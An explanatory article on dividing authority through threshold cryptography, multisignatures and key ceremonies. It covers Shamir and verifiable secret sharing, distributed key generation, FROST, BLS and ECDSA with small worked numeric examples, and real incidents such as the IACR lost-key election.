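# Threshold cryptography, multisignatures and key ceremonies as ways to divide authority

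## What does it mean to split authority with keys?

Threshold cryptography and multisignature schemes divide control over an action among several people or organizations, so that none of them can act alone. Each participant holds a cryptographic key, or a piece of one, and the action can go ahead only when enough of them use what they hold. These schemes usually follow an m-of-n rule, where any m of the n key holders can act together and m is called the threshold. Under a 3-of-7 rule, for example, any three of the seven key holders can act, but two cannot. Key ceremonies are scripted, witnessed and recorded events at which people create, use or destroy important keys.

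*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives an early example of why an organization might split a key. A company signs its checks digitally. If every executive has a copy of the signing key, any of them can easily pay a bill or steal money. If every executive must help sign every check, theft is hard, but one absence stops all payments. The usual compromise was to require three signatures, and Shamir showed how to build that requirement into the key itself, so that a dishonest executive would need two accomplices. He thought such schemes were ideal for groups whose members distrust one another and have conflicting interests but must cooperate.

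### Keys, signatures and hashes

Consider a company with three officers: a treasurer, a controller and a chief executive. Its bank may send money from the main account only if two of the three approve, which is a 2-of-3 rule. The treasurer wants to pay a supplier $400,000, and the controller agrees.

Each officer has a pair of keys, which are essentially very large, mathematically related numbers. The officer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the bank and anyone else who asks. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the private key from the public one.

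A digital signature is a string of bits that the treasurer's computer calculates from the payment order and the treasurer's private key. The bank checks it with the matching public key. The check succeeds only if someone signed the order with the treasurer's private key and nobody has altered it since. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets for federal agencies, a signature can also serve as evidence before a third party, since the signer cannot easily disown it later.

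Orders, contracts and software can be long, so signing programs first run them through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short string called a message digest. Changing $400,000 to $900,000 in an order gives a completely different digest, and finding two orders with the same digest is infeasible in practice. The treasurer signs the digest. The bank then computes the digest of the order it received and checks the signature against that digest.

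All of this depends on the private key staying private. A thief who copies the treasurer's key can make signatures that the bank cannot tell from the treasurer's own. NIST therefore warns signers to guard their keys, and adds that a product can conform to the standard while the system around it is insecure. Requiring a second officer's signature is one answer, because the thief then needs two keys. Ideally, the two officers keep their keys in different places.

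### Enforcement by procedure and by mathematics

The company could run its 2-of-3 rule without cryptography by writing it into a policy manual and telling a clerk to wait for two officers' approval before sending any payment. This is enforcement by procedure, and the rule holds only as long as people follow it, because the clerk still has the power to send the money. Enforcement by mathematics takes that power away. If the bank's payment system accepts only orders with valid signatures from two officers, a clerk who ignores the manual can't create an order that the bank would accept.

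The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, the best-known forerunner of m-of-n schemes, shows how strict procedural rules can be. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the rule is meant to minimize and detect opportunities for a lone person to perform an incorrect or unauthorized act on a weapon. Places where someone could do so are called "no-lone zones". A team has at least two people, each of whom must be authorized by a commander, certified as reliable, trained, and able to spot a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. Anyone who finds that a lone person had the opportunity to tamper must report it, even without signs of tampering.

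Most of this depends on people watching each other, but the Air Force adds hardware in places. In one maintenance procedure at a missile site, two combination locks secure an entrance, and no team member may know both combinations. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that launching from an American silo requires turning two keys at points too far apart for one person to reach both in the time allowed. This prevents an officer from launching alone, even one who ignores regulations.

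Banks make a similar distinction. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* defines dual control as an arrangement in which one employee has the key to the vault cash and another has the combination, so that neither can reach the money alone. In BankersOnline's *ATM Vault Internal Controls*, the consultant Susann Kunz opposes the weaker practice of "dual presence", in which two employees merely go to the machine together, arguing that it protects neither the bank nor its staff. Examiners from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, check whether staff count currency shipments under dual control. Country Bank, a US bank, applies the practice to wire transfers by requiring one authorized user to initiate a transfer and another to approve it.

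But electronic approvals can look stronger than they are. Blockdaemon's *Mind The Gap* (2024) describes a typical arrangement in which an agent, either a person or a program, holds the private key, collects and records the approvals, and then signs. If the company with three officers worked this way, its files would show two approvals for every proper transfer. The agent could still sign a transfer that no officer had seen, and the records would only help determine afterwards who was to blame. Blockdaemon proposes making the signature from the approvers' own contributions, so that it cannot exist until enough of them have approved. Blockdaemon sells services of this kind and so has an interest in the argument, but the gap between approving and signing is real. A good test of any system that supposedly needs several approvals is whether anyone could produce the final authorization alone.

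The mathematics only controls who can produce a valid signature. Another component, the gate, must check the approval before allowing the action. In the example, the gate is the bank's payment system, and an engineer at the bank who can send money without passing the check doesn't need anyone's key. The nuclear rule has a similar gap higher in the chain of command, since two officers must turn their keys in the silo but the US president can order a launch alone.

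Procedure also has an advantage because people can set it aside for a good reason. The US Air Force allows departures from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, and it requires a report of the event. A cryptographic rule allows no exceptions unless its designers built them in.

### What each technique divides

Secret sharing divides a stored secret, often a private key, into n shares, so that any m of them recover it and fewer than m reveal nothing about it. Doing the same with metal locks quickly becomes impractical. Shamir cites a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five there must be a lock that none of the five can open, and eleven people can form 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252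 keys. With Shamir's polynomial method, each scientist keeps one share no longer than the secret. The method is weakest when the group uses the secret, because someone has to bring the shares together. In Shamir's check-signing scheme, the company's device makes a temporary copy of the whole key and later destroys it.

A multisignature divides approval into separate signatures. The treasurer and the controller each sign the payment order with their own private key, and the bank verifies the signatures and counts them. In some schemes, the verifier combines the signatures instead of counting them. Nobody assembles a shared secret, and a bank that counts separate signatures can see whose keys were used. However, the bank's software needs all three public keys and must apply the 2-of-3 rule, which a system designed to check a single signature cannot do.

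A threshold signature divides the act of signing. The company's one private key exists only as key shares, one for each officer. Any two officers' computers each do part of the calculation and together produce one ordinary-looking signature, without rebuilding the key. The bank checks it with one public key, as it would any other signature. *draft-hallambaker-threshold-sigs*, Hallam-Baker's proposal for an internet standard, recommends the technique for older applications that do not support multisignatures, since outside software need not know how the company controls its key. Official standards are at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026) invited researchers to submit schemes whose outputs are interchangeable with those of ordinary schemes, and any recommendations will come only after public analysis.

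A key ceremony divides the handling of a key among several people. Someone has to generate the key, load it into a device and eventually destroy it, and a technician who did this alone could keep a copy that would defeat every later safeguard. The organization therefore writes a script, assigns its steps to different people, invites witnesses and records what happens. The security of the cryptography depends on how well people carry out this procedure. The best-known ceremonies protect the key for the root of the internet's domain name system, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses.

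### Quorums and blocking groups

In an m-of-n rule, m must be high enough that a thief or a small conspiracy can't easily gather enough keys, but low enough that the remaining keyholders can still act if some die, lose their keys or refuse.

A quorum is a set of at least m of the n key holders acting together. A blocking group is any n − m + 1 key holders. They can prevent action by refusing to take part or by losing their keys, because only m − 1 holders then remain, one short of a quorum.

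Under a 3-of-7 rule, any three holders can act and any five can block action. The group can still act after losing four keys, but an attacker needs only three. Under a 5-of-7 rule, an attacker needs five keys, but losing three locks the group out permanently. The smallest quorum and the smallest blocking group always add up to one more than the number of holders, which is eight in both cases. If the number of holders is fixed, raising the quorum by one therefore lowers the number needed to block by one.

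| Rule | Holders needed to act | Holders needed to block | Lost keys the group can survive | Stolen keys it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Shamir saw the power to block as something to allocate on purpose. With a suitable threshold, a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block an action. He warned against giving every member a veto, which can paralyze the group.

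In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, could not recover the result of an online vote because a trustee had lost a private key. Three members of its election committee served as trustees, each with part of the key material, and decrypting the result required all three. According to the association's announcement, circulated by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, this rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or learn how individuals had voted. It also meant that any one trustee could block decryption. The announcement describes the loss as an honest mistake, but a trustee who refused to cooperate would have had the same effect.

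No official could waive the rule, so the association had to hold the election again. heise online's *WTF*, a news report, suggests that the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. They chose a 2-of-3 rule for the new vote, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). The new rule still works if one key is lost, but it also lets any two trustees collude without the third, which the old rule prevented.

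In all these cases people hold the keys and decide what to do with them. AI systems complicate this because they can propose and carry out actions themselves, some of which could do serious harm. A developer might give keys to a regulator and several outside organizations, so that an AI system could take a high-consequence action only if five of seven holders agreed. The cryptography could prove that five keys were used, but not that five people understood what they were approving or that different people controlled the keys. Real quorums have failed in both ways. Can these methods work for actions taken by AI systems despite these limits?

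## How is a secret divided so that too few shares reveal nothing?

Cutting a key into pieces does not divide it safely. If a company cuts a 20-digit combination into five four-digit pieces, a thief with four of them has only 10,000 combinations left to try, and the company would have to search the same number of combinations if it lost one piece. Shamir's method avoids both problems by using a fact from school algebra, that m points determine exactly one polynomial of degree m − 1 or less. For example, two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

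### Shares as points on a curve

The dealer, who divides the secret, chooses a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of holders. All arithmetic is done modulo p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The dealer then constructs a polynomial f(x) of degree m − 1 whose constant term is the secret, picking every other coefficient at random from 0 to p − 1. Holder number i receives f(i) as a share, and nobody receives f(0), which is the secret.

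Suppose the secret is 11, the rule is 3-of-5 and p is 17. (A real key needs a much larger prime, or the dealer can split the key into blocks and share each one separately.) Since m is 3, the polynomial has two random coefficients. If the dealer draws 4 and 7, the polynomial is f(x) = 11 + 4x + 7x².

| Holder (x) | 11 + 4x + 7x² | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 47 | 13 |
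| 3 | 86 | 1 |
| 4 | 139 | 3 |
| 5 | 206 | 2 |

Three holders can recover the secret by Lagrange interpolation, a standard way of finding a polynomial from points on it. They multiply each share by a coefficient and add the results. The coefficient depends only on which holders take part. For each holder, it is the product of the other participants' numbers, divided by the product of the differences between those numbers and the holder's own. For holders 1, 2 and 3, this gives:

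- Holder 1: (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3
- Holder 2: (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2) × (3 − 2)) = −3
- Holder 3: (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3) × (2 − 3)) = 1

The sum is 3 × 5 − 3 × 13 + 1 × 1 = −23. Adding 17 twice brings it into the range from 0 to 16 and gives 11, the secret.

Other groups of three get fractional coefficients. Holders 1, 2 and 4, for example, need 8/3, −2 and 1/3. The modulus p must be prime so that division by anything except zero always works. Modulo 17, a third is 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The three coefficients become 14, −2 and 6, and the sum is again 11.

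The dealer can also give some people more power by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example of a company that requires three shares to sign a check, the president gets three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can then sign alone, and a vice-president needs only one colleague.

The mathematician G. R. Blakley published a different, geometric scheme in the same year. *Lecture 8* (Block, 2026) describes it with lines and planes. Under a 2-of-n rule, the secret is a point and each holder gets a line through it, so any two lines cross at the secret. Under a 3-of-n rule, each holder gets a plane, and three planes meet at one point. Shamir considered Blakley's method somewhat less efficient than his own, and the software described below uses Shamir's.

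### What two holders can work out

Suppose holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, 5 and 13, and try to guess the secret. They know the rule, the prime and the method, and lack only a third share. For each secret they might guess, exactly one polynomial passes through both of their points:

| Guessed secret | Polynomial that fits both shares | Share that holder 3 would then have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 12x + 10x² | 7 |
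| 1 | 1 + 2x + 2x² | 8 |
| 11 | 11 + 4x + 7x² | 1 |
| 14 | 14 + 8x + 0x² | 4 |
| 16 | 16 + 5x + x² | 6 |

The same is true of the twelve guesses missing from the table. Since the dealer drew the coefficients at random, all 17 polynomials were equally likely, and the two shares give no reason to prefer one to another. Pooling their shares should therefore leave the holders' beliefs about the secret unchanged. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. It holds however much computing power the holders have, because even an infinitely fast computer could list the 17 candidates but would have no way to choose among them.

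The dealer has to use remainders. With ordinary whole numbers, the first two shares would have been 22 and 47, and their holders could work out that the secret is odd and no greater than 13, which leaves only seven candidates. The dealer also has to allow zero as a coefficient. If the dealer always included an x² term, the two holders could rule out 14 as the secret.

However, perfect secrecy only concerns what the shares reveal. If the secret is a private signing key, someone with unlimited computing power could derive it from the public key without any shares. The proof also doesn't cover the program that does the arithmetic. HashiCorp's security bulletin *HCSEC-2023-10* (2023) describes a flaw in Vault, a program in which companies store passwords and keys. Vault's version of Shamir's scheme looked up results in precomputed tables, and the time these lookups took depended on the numbers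 involved. An attacker with access to the same machine who observed many recoveries could have narrowed the search for the shares. HashiCorp has since fixed the flaw.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

Shamir's scheme alone also gives the holders no way to detect a false share. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares to recover the secret, and holder 1 reports 16 instead of 5. The sum becomes 3 × 16 − 3 × 13 + 1 = 10. The other two believe the secret is 10, but holder 1 knows that the lie lowered the result by one and that the real secret is 11.

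*How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* shows that a single participant can, with high probability, trick all the others into accepting a wrong secret. The cheater has to know which holders will take part, since this determines the coefficients used to reconstruct the secret, but not what their shares are. Choosing a prime far larger than any legitimate secret doesn't prevent this. A random wrong result would then usually look wrong, but the cheater can lower the result by exactly one, and a number one below a legitimate secret is nearly always legitimate too.

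The dealer could sign each share so that holders can spot a forgery, but a signature doesn't help if the dealer cheats. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, considered a cheating dealer the deeper problem. In the example, a dealer might give holder 5 a properly signed 9 instead of 2. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would still recover 11, but holders 1, 2 and 5 would recover 15, and neither group would necessarily notice the error.

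Feldman's remedy was to have the dealer publish a disguised copy of the polynomial so that each holder can check their share against it. In the simplest version, everyone agrees on a large prime P and a number g, and the dealer publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient, modulo P. These numbers are called commitments because the dealer cannot change the coefficients afterwards without being caught. Computing a power is easy, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover the exponent from the result, when the numbers are large.

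The check works because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. If C₀, C₁ and C₂ are the commitments to the secret and the two random coefficients, holder i tests whether

g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²)  (modulo P)

The right-hand side evaluates the polynomial at i in the exponent, so the holder never sees the coefficients. A higher threshold adds terms to the product.

The running example uses P = 103 and g = 8, whose powers repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8¹¹, 8⁴ and 8⁷, which leave the remainders 23, 79 and 72 when divided by 103. Holder 2, whose share is 13, computes 8¹³ and gets 30. The commitments give 23 × 79² × 72⁴, which also leaves 30, so the share is good. If holder 1 later reports the false share 16, anyone can detect it, because 8¹⁶ leaves 13 while 23 × 79 × 72 leaves 14.

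Holders can do this without questioning the dealer or each other. Earlier schemes required such exchanges, and Feldman thought removing them would make it possible to share a secret among an entire nation. All holders must see the same commitments, because otherwise a dishonest dealer could send each holder a bad share and a different set of commitments that matched it.

The commitments also weaken the secrecy. Anyone who sees the number 23 in this example can try all 17 powers of 8 and discover that the secret is 11. With numbers of realistic size the search is hopeless for today's computers, but the secret is now safe only as long as discrete logarithms remain hard. (Feldman's full scheme is more careful than the simple version, since it hides the secret in a few bits of a random exponent, and he relied on results that guessing those bits is as hard as finding the exponent.)

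Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, made the opposite trade. His dealer draws a second random polynomial, r(x), and sends each holder two numbers, f(i) and r(i). Each commitment now mixes a coefficient a of the first polynomial with the matching coefficient b of the second, in the form E = g^a × h^b. Here h is another public number, and nobody may know which power of g it equals. The check becomes

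g^f(i) × h^r(i) = E₀ × E₁^i × E₂^(i²)  (modulo P)

For every possible secret, exactly one value of b would have produced the same E₀, so the commitments reveal nothing, however much computing power an attacker has. But a dealer who found out which power of g equals h could hand out inconsistent shares that pass the check. Each holder must also store twice as much.

Pedersen proved that no scheme of this kind, in which only the dealer sends messages, can combine perfect secrecy with a check that even a dealer with unlimited computing power cannot fool. If no bad share could pass the check, every number that passed for holder 3 would lead to the same secret. Holders 1 and 2 could then try numbers until one passed, use it as the missing share and recover the secret. This might take an enormous amount of computing, but perfect secrecy must hold against any amount.

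The choice between the two schemes depends partly on how long the secret must stay confidential. An attacker can copy Feldman's commitments today and wait decades for a computer that can solve the discrete logarithm problem, whereas a dishonest dealer using Pedersen's scheme has to solve it before sending out the last share in order to cheat. Pedersen's scheme therefore seems better for long-lived secrets. For a private signing key, this advantage mostly disappears because the public key is usually a power of g, which exposes the private key to the same attack.

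### Generating a key that nobody has seen

Verifiable sharing proves that the dealer handed out consistent shares, but the dealer still knows the secret and could keep a copy. If the secret is a new key rather than an existing document or password, the group can avoid having a dealer. In distributed key generation, each member picks a random number and divides it into shares for the group. The key is the sum of these random numbers, but nobody ever calculates it.

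*A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (Pedersen, 1991) set out an early protocol. In a small example of it, again modulo 17, three members use a 2-of-3 rule. Each member picks a random number, splits it into shares using a straight line, and then adds up the shares they receive.

| Dealer | Random number | Polynomial | Share for Ann | Share for Ben | Share for Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
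| Ann | 6 | 6 + 2x | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Cara | 13 | 13 + x | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Sum (modulo 17) | never calculated | never calculated | 2 | 10 | 1 |

The sums 2, 10 and 1 all lie on the line 11 + 8x, so they are valid 2-of-3 shares of the key 11. Any two of the three members could recover this key, though none of them has seen it. They can compute the public key without recovering the private one. Each member publishes g raised to their own random number, and the product of these values is the public key, g raised to the private key. With the earlier g and P, the members publish 9, 76 and 30, whose product leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by P, as does 8¹¹.

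Pedersen added several precautions against cheating. The members first publish sealed versions of their values and open them only after everyone has published theirs, which stops the last member from choosing a value in response to the others. Each member also publishes Feldman-style commitments and signs every share. A member who receives a bad share publishes it with the sender's signature, so everyone can see who sent it.

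The protocol requires an honest majority, which Pedersen expressed as n ≥ 2m − 1 for an m-of-n rule. A 3-of-5 rule meets this condition, but a 5-of-7 rule does not, because it is supposed to withstand four dishonest members, a majority of the seven. Cryptographers have since developed versions of Feldman's sharing for groups with a dishonest majority.

Even with an honest majority, the key may not be perfectly random. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2007) describes how an attacker who controls only a few members can make some key values more likely than others. The paper presents a replacement protocol that avoids this flaw but requires more communication. It also proves that Pedersen's simpler protocol is still good enough for some purposes, including a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, a widely studied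 signature scheme. Distributed key generation is therefore still worth considering despite the bias, but it matters which protocol a product uses and for what.

### Where the recovered secret sits

Even with these improvements, whoever controls the place where a quorum combines its shares can copy the recovered secret. In Shamir's check-signing company, the secret is exposed only for as long as one signature takes, but in current software it can be exposed for much longer.

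OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, is a server that stores passwords, keys and other secrets for an organization's programs. By default, it splits its "unseal key" into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct the key, according to OpenBao's *Security model*. The server starts in a "sealed" state, in which it can find its encrypted data but not read it. To unseal it, operators enter their shares one at a time, from different computers if they like, according to OpenBao's *Seal/Unseal*. When the third share arrives, the server reconstructs the unseal key and uses it to decrypt the root key. The root key decrypts a third key, which decrypts the data.

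The root key then stays in the server's memory, and the server remains unsealed until someone seals it, it restarts or its storage fails beyond recovery. During that time, users and programs get their secrets under ordinary access rules, without asking the share holders to approve each request. Although unsealing the server takes three people, one operator with root privileges can seal it, so a single person can respond to a break-in.

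OpenBao's developers do not claim to protect a running server against an attacker who can inspect its memory or run code on the underlying machine. HashiCorp's *Security model* gives the same 3-of-5 default for Vault and lists the same exclusions. An administrator with enough control over the machine could therefore take the root key without any shares.

The key can also end up on disk, because when memory runs short, the operating system moves some of its contents to a part of the disk called swap. Vault used to prevent this by locking its memory in place, and OpenBao inherited the feature. OpenBao's *mlock removal* explains that the developers dropped it because, given how OpenBao now stores data, locking would load the entire database into memory and could crash the server. Operators have to disable or encrypt swap themselves, and if they forget, a readable copy of the root key may remain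 on disk.

Storing shares together for convenience can undo the division even before anyone recovers the key. Entering shares by hand after every restart is slow, and software vendors offer ways around it. Kubermatic's *OpenBao User Guide* describes an installer that by default splits the key into shares, unseals every server and then stores the shares in a single record. Anyone who can read that record has a full quorum, so a single theft can expose the key even though the organization uses Shamir's scheme.

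In OpenBao's alternative, "auto unseal", an outside device or cloud service decrypts the root key. People still hold shares, called recovery keys, and a quorum of them can authorize certain sensitive operations, but OpenBao warns that recovery keys cannot decrypt the root key. If someone permanently deletes the service's key, the data is lost even if every share holder cooperates and the backups are intact. Someone who can use the service's key and read the stored data can get the root key without any share holder's help. The quorum's power over the sensitive operations depends on the software that checks the recovery keys, rather than on holding the secret.

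A server that decrypts data all day needs a working key in memory, so some exposure is unavoidable. The weights of an AI model running on an ordinary server are exposed in a similar way. Secret sharing protects the decryption key well while it is in storage or the server is switched off. A signing key can avoid this exposure altogether if its holders use threshold signatures.

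## How can several parties sign without rebuilding the key?

A group can sign without assembling a private key in one place by using either multisignatures, which a verifier counts, or threshold signatures, which the members compute jointly from key shares. The choice affects what outsiders learn about the group and how much complicated cryptography the group has to trust.

### Counting separate signatures

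On the Bitcoin network, each sum of money has a short script that sets out what a spender must provide. A 2-of-3 script lists three public keys and requires signatures from any two of them. To spend the money, the owners publish the script with two signatures on the transaction, and every computer that validates it checks those signatures against the three keys. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call this the trivial design, because the group's public key is a list of its members' public keys and its signature is a list of ordinary signatures. They say the design has many benefits, but the group's signature takes up more space and takes longer to check as more signers are required.

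A Safe wallet on the Ethereum network uses a smart contract, a program that all the network's computers run identically, to count signatures. The contract holds the money and stores a list of owners and a threshold. Owners sign a proposed payment with their own keys, and someone submits the signatures together. The contract identifies who made each signature and pays only if valid signatures from different owners reach the threshold. Each signature also covers a running number, so nobody can reuse an old one. Thieves still emptied a Safe wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit in 2025 by deceiving its signers.

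In both examples the signers can work alone, on different days and with ordinary equipment. Many organizations keep private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses them only when authorized. Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that off-the-shelf HSMs can make ordinary signatures but not a signer's part of a threshold signature.

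A threshold signature asks more of the signers and less of everyone else:

| | Bitcoin 2-of-3 script | Safe wallet | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the rule | Every computer that validates the transaction | The smart contract | The way the key is divided |
| What an observer sees | Three public keys, the threshold and which two keys signed | The owners, the threshold and which owners signed | One public key and one signature |
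| Size and cost of checking | Grow with each signature | Grow with each signature | The same as for a single signer |
| What the verifier needs | Support for such scripts | The ability to run the contract | An ordinary signature check |
| What the signers do | Sign separately | Sign separately | Usually exchange messages while signing |

Whether a group should want to hide how many signers it needs and which ones signed depends on what the group does. In one of Boneh and Komlo's examples, a company divides its web server's key among several machines. It would rather attackers not learn how many machines they need to break into, or which ones are running. In another, three of five bank executives must authorize a transfer, and if the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three authorized it.

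The two designs also differ in how a group recovers from theft. Porechna notes that a stolen multisignature key remains dangerous until the group publicly replaces it. Holders of a threshold key can issue themselves new shares of the same key, which makes a stolen share useless as long as the thief has fewer than m shares.

### FROST, step by step

FROST is a threshold version of the Schnorr signature scheme. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in detail. The document, RFC 9591, is part of the numbered series that includes the internet's technical standards, but it is not itself a standard.

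FROST usually runs on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. G is a fixed public point, and a private key x gives the public key Y = x·G. Finding x from Y is again the discrete logarithm problem, so multiplying G by a number serves the same purpose as raising g to a power in the earlier examples.

The signers first need shares of a key, from a dealer or from distributed key generation. They also need a coordinator to pass messages between them. The coordinator can be one of the signers or a server, and it learns no secrets. Signing then takes six steps:

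1. Each signer i draws two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, for this signature only. These numbers, known as nonces, stay secret. The signer sends the coordinator two commitments to them, Dᵢ = dᵢ·G and Eᵢ = eᵢ·G.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. From these, the group's public key and each signer's number, a hash function produces a binding factor ρᵢ for each signer.
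3. Each signer combines all the commitments into a single point R, the sum of Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ over all the signers.
4. Each signer computes the challenge, c = H(R, Y, message), where H is a hash function.
5. Each signer replies with zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c. Here sᵢ is the signer's key share and λᵢ is the Lagrange coefficient used to recover a secret from shares.
6. The coordinator adds the replies to get z. The signature is the pair (R, z).

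A verifier recomputes c and checks that z·G = R + c·Y.

Ann, Ben and Cara, who generated a 2-of-3 key in the previous section, can try this with small numbers, using powers of 8 modulo 103 in place of curve points. Ann's share is 2, Ben's is 10 and the public key is 23. The private key is 11, though none of them knows it. Suppose Ann and Ben sign, and the hash function gives the binding factors 6 and 2 and the challenge 4.

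| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Key share, s | 2 | 10 |
| Secret nonces, d and e | 3 and 5 | 7 and 12 |
| Published commitments, D and E | 100 and 14 | 72 and 81 |
| Binding factor, ρ | 6 | 2 |
| d + e·ρ (modulo 17) | 16 | 14 |
| Lagrange coefficient, λ | 2 | −1 |
| Reply, z (modulo 17) | 16 + 2 × 2 × 4 = 15 | 14 − 10 × 4 = 8 |

The commitments combine to R = 100 × 14⁶ × 72 × 81², which is 30 modulo 103. The replies add up to 23, which is 6 modulo 17, so the signature is (30, 6). The verifier accepts it because 8⁶ and 30 × 23⁴ are both 9 modulo 103.

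The check succeeds because the Lagrange coefficients make the two shares add up to the whole key inside the sum. Modulo 17, Ann and Ben's combined nonce is 16 + 14 = 13, and 13 + 11 × 4 is again 6. One person holding the key 11 and the nonce 13 would have produced the same signature. Software that checks Ed25519 signatures, a common type of Schnorr signature, therefore accepts FROST's without changes. Such a signature is 64 bytes long however many people took part.

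The nonces keep Ann's share secret, because her reply of 15 would fit any share given suitable nonces. If she used the same nonces for two signatures, however, others could compare her replies and work out her share. Connolly and colleagues therefore require signers to delete their nonces after use. They also forbid signers from calculating nonces from the message, which is how a lone Ed25519 signer does it. In a group, a dishonest member could ask for the same message to be signed twice and give different commitments each time, which would change the challenge but not Ann's nonces.

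### Why FROST needs binding factors

Suppose each signer used only one nonce per session and replied with zᵢ = dᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c. A dishonest Ben could start many signing sessions with Ann at once, each for a harmless payment, and wait for her commitment in each before choosing his own. His choice changes the challenge but not Ann's commitment. He could then search for a set of choices that makes the challenges from all the sessions add up to the challenge for a payment he invented and Ann has never seen. Since her replies are simple sums, adding them would give Ben her part of a valid signature on that payment. The search gets easier as the number of open sessions grows.

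The binding factor prevents this because Ann's effective nonce, d + e·ρ, depends on the message and on everyone's commitments. Whenever Ben changes his commitment, Ann's contribution to R changes too, and so does the sum he was trying to match. Other schemes add a round in which signers commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's. FROST needs only two rounds, even when many sessions run at once.

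According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who corrupts the coordinator and up to m − 1 signers still cannot forge a signature. But any participating signer can make a signing attempt fail by sending a bad reply. The coordinator can test each reply separately to identify who sent the bad one, then try again without that signer. ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST, lets honest signers finish despite such disruption.

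Cryptographers are still working out what happens if an attacker chooses which signers to corrupt during signing. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026), which presents a strengthened variant of FROST, cites one paper that describes a "plausible attack" of this kind and another that proves FROST secure against it under idealized assumptions.

FROST also does not check what the signers are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each signer examine the message before signing, because otherwise the signers would help sign anything the coordinator sent them.

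### Why BLS is easy to divide and ECDSA is hard

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, are even easier to divide. The signer hashes the message to a point M on a curve and multiplies it by the private key x to get the signature x·M. The verifier uses a pairing, a function of two points, to check whether the signature is the same multiple of M as the public key is of G.

BLS signing uses no nonces, so Ann can send 2·M and Ben 10·M without speaking to each other, and anyone can combine the two with the usual coefficients. Twice Ann's part minus Ben's is −6·M, which is 11·M modulo 17, the signature the whole key would have made. BLS signatures under different keys can also be added into one short signature, which is useful when a verifier has to check approvals from thousands of computers. But pairings are relatively slow to compute, and much existing software cannot check BLS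 signatures.

ECDSA, the signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum adopted first, is much harder to split among several parties than Schnorr, because signing requires dividing by a secret instead of only adding secrets together. The main part of an ECDSA signature is (h + r·x) ÷ k, where h is the digest of the message, x is the private key, k is a secret nonce and r is a number derived from k·G.

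Shares are easy to add because the members can each add their own numbers and then combine the results, but division does not work this way. Suppose Ann and Ben hold 2 and 3, so the nonce is 5. Modulo 17, the inverses of 2 and 3 are 9 and 6, which add up to 15, but the inverse of 5 is 7. Even if the group obtained shares of the inverse, it would still have to multiply them by shares of the key, and the product includes terms such as Ann's secret times Ben's.

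Many protocols solve this with Paillier encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Ann encrypts her number and sends it to Ben, who calculates with it without being able to read it. He adds a random number to disguise the result, which Ann then decrypts. A dishonest signer could send a badly formed number to learn something from the reply, so signers must attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a number is well formed without revealing it.

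### What went wrong in real products

Wallet companies accepted this complexity because so much money sits in accounts that require ECDSA signatures. In *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023) put the amount that joint-computation wallets protect at hundreds of billions of dollars. They work for Fireblocks, which sells such wallets. The wallet flaws they found became known as BitForge.

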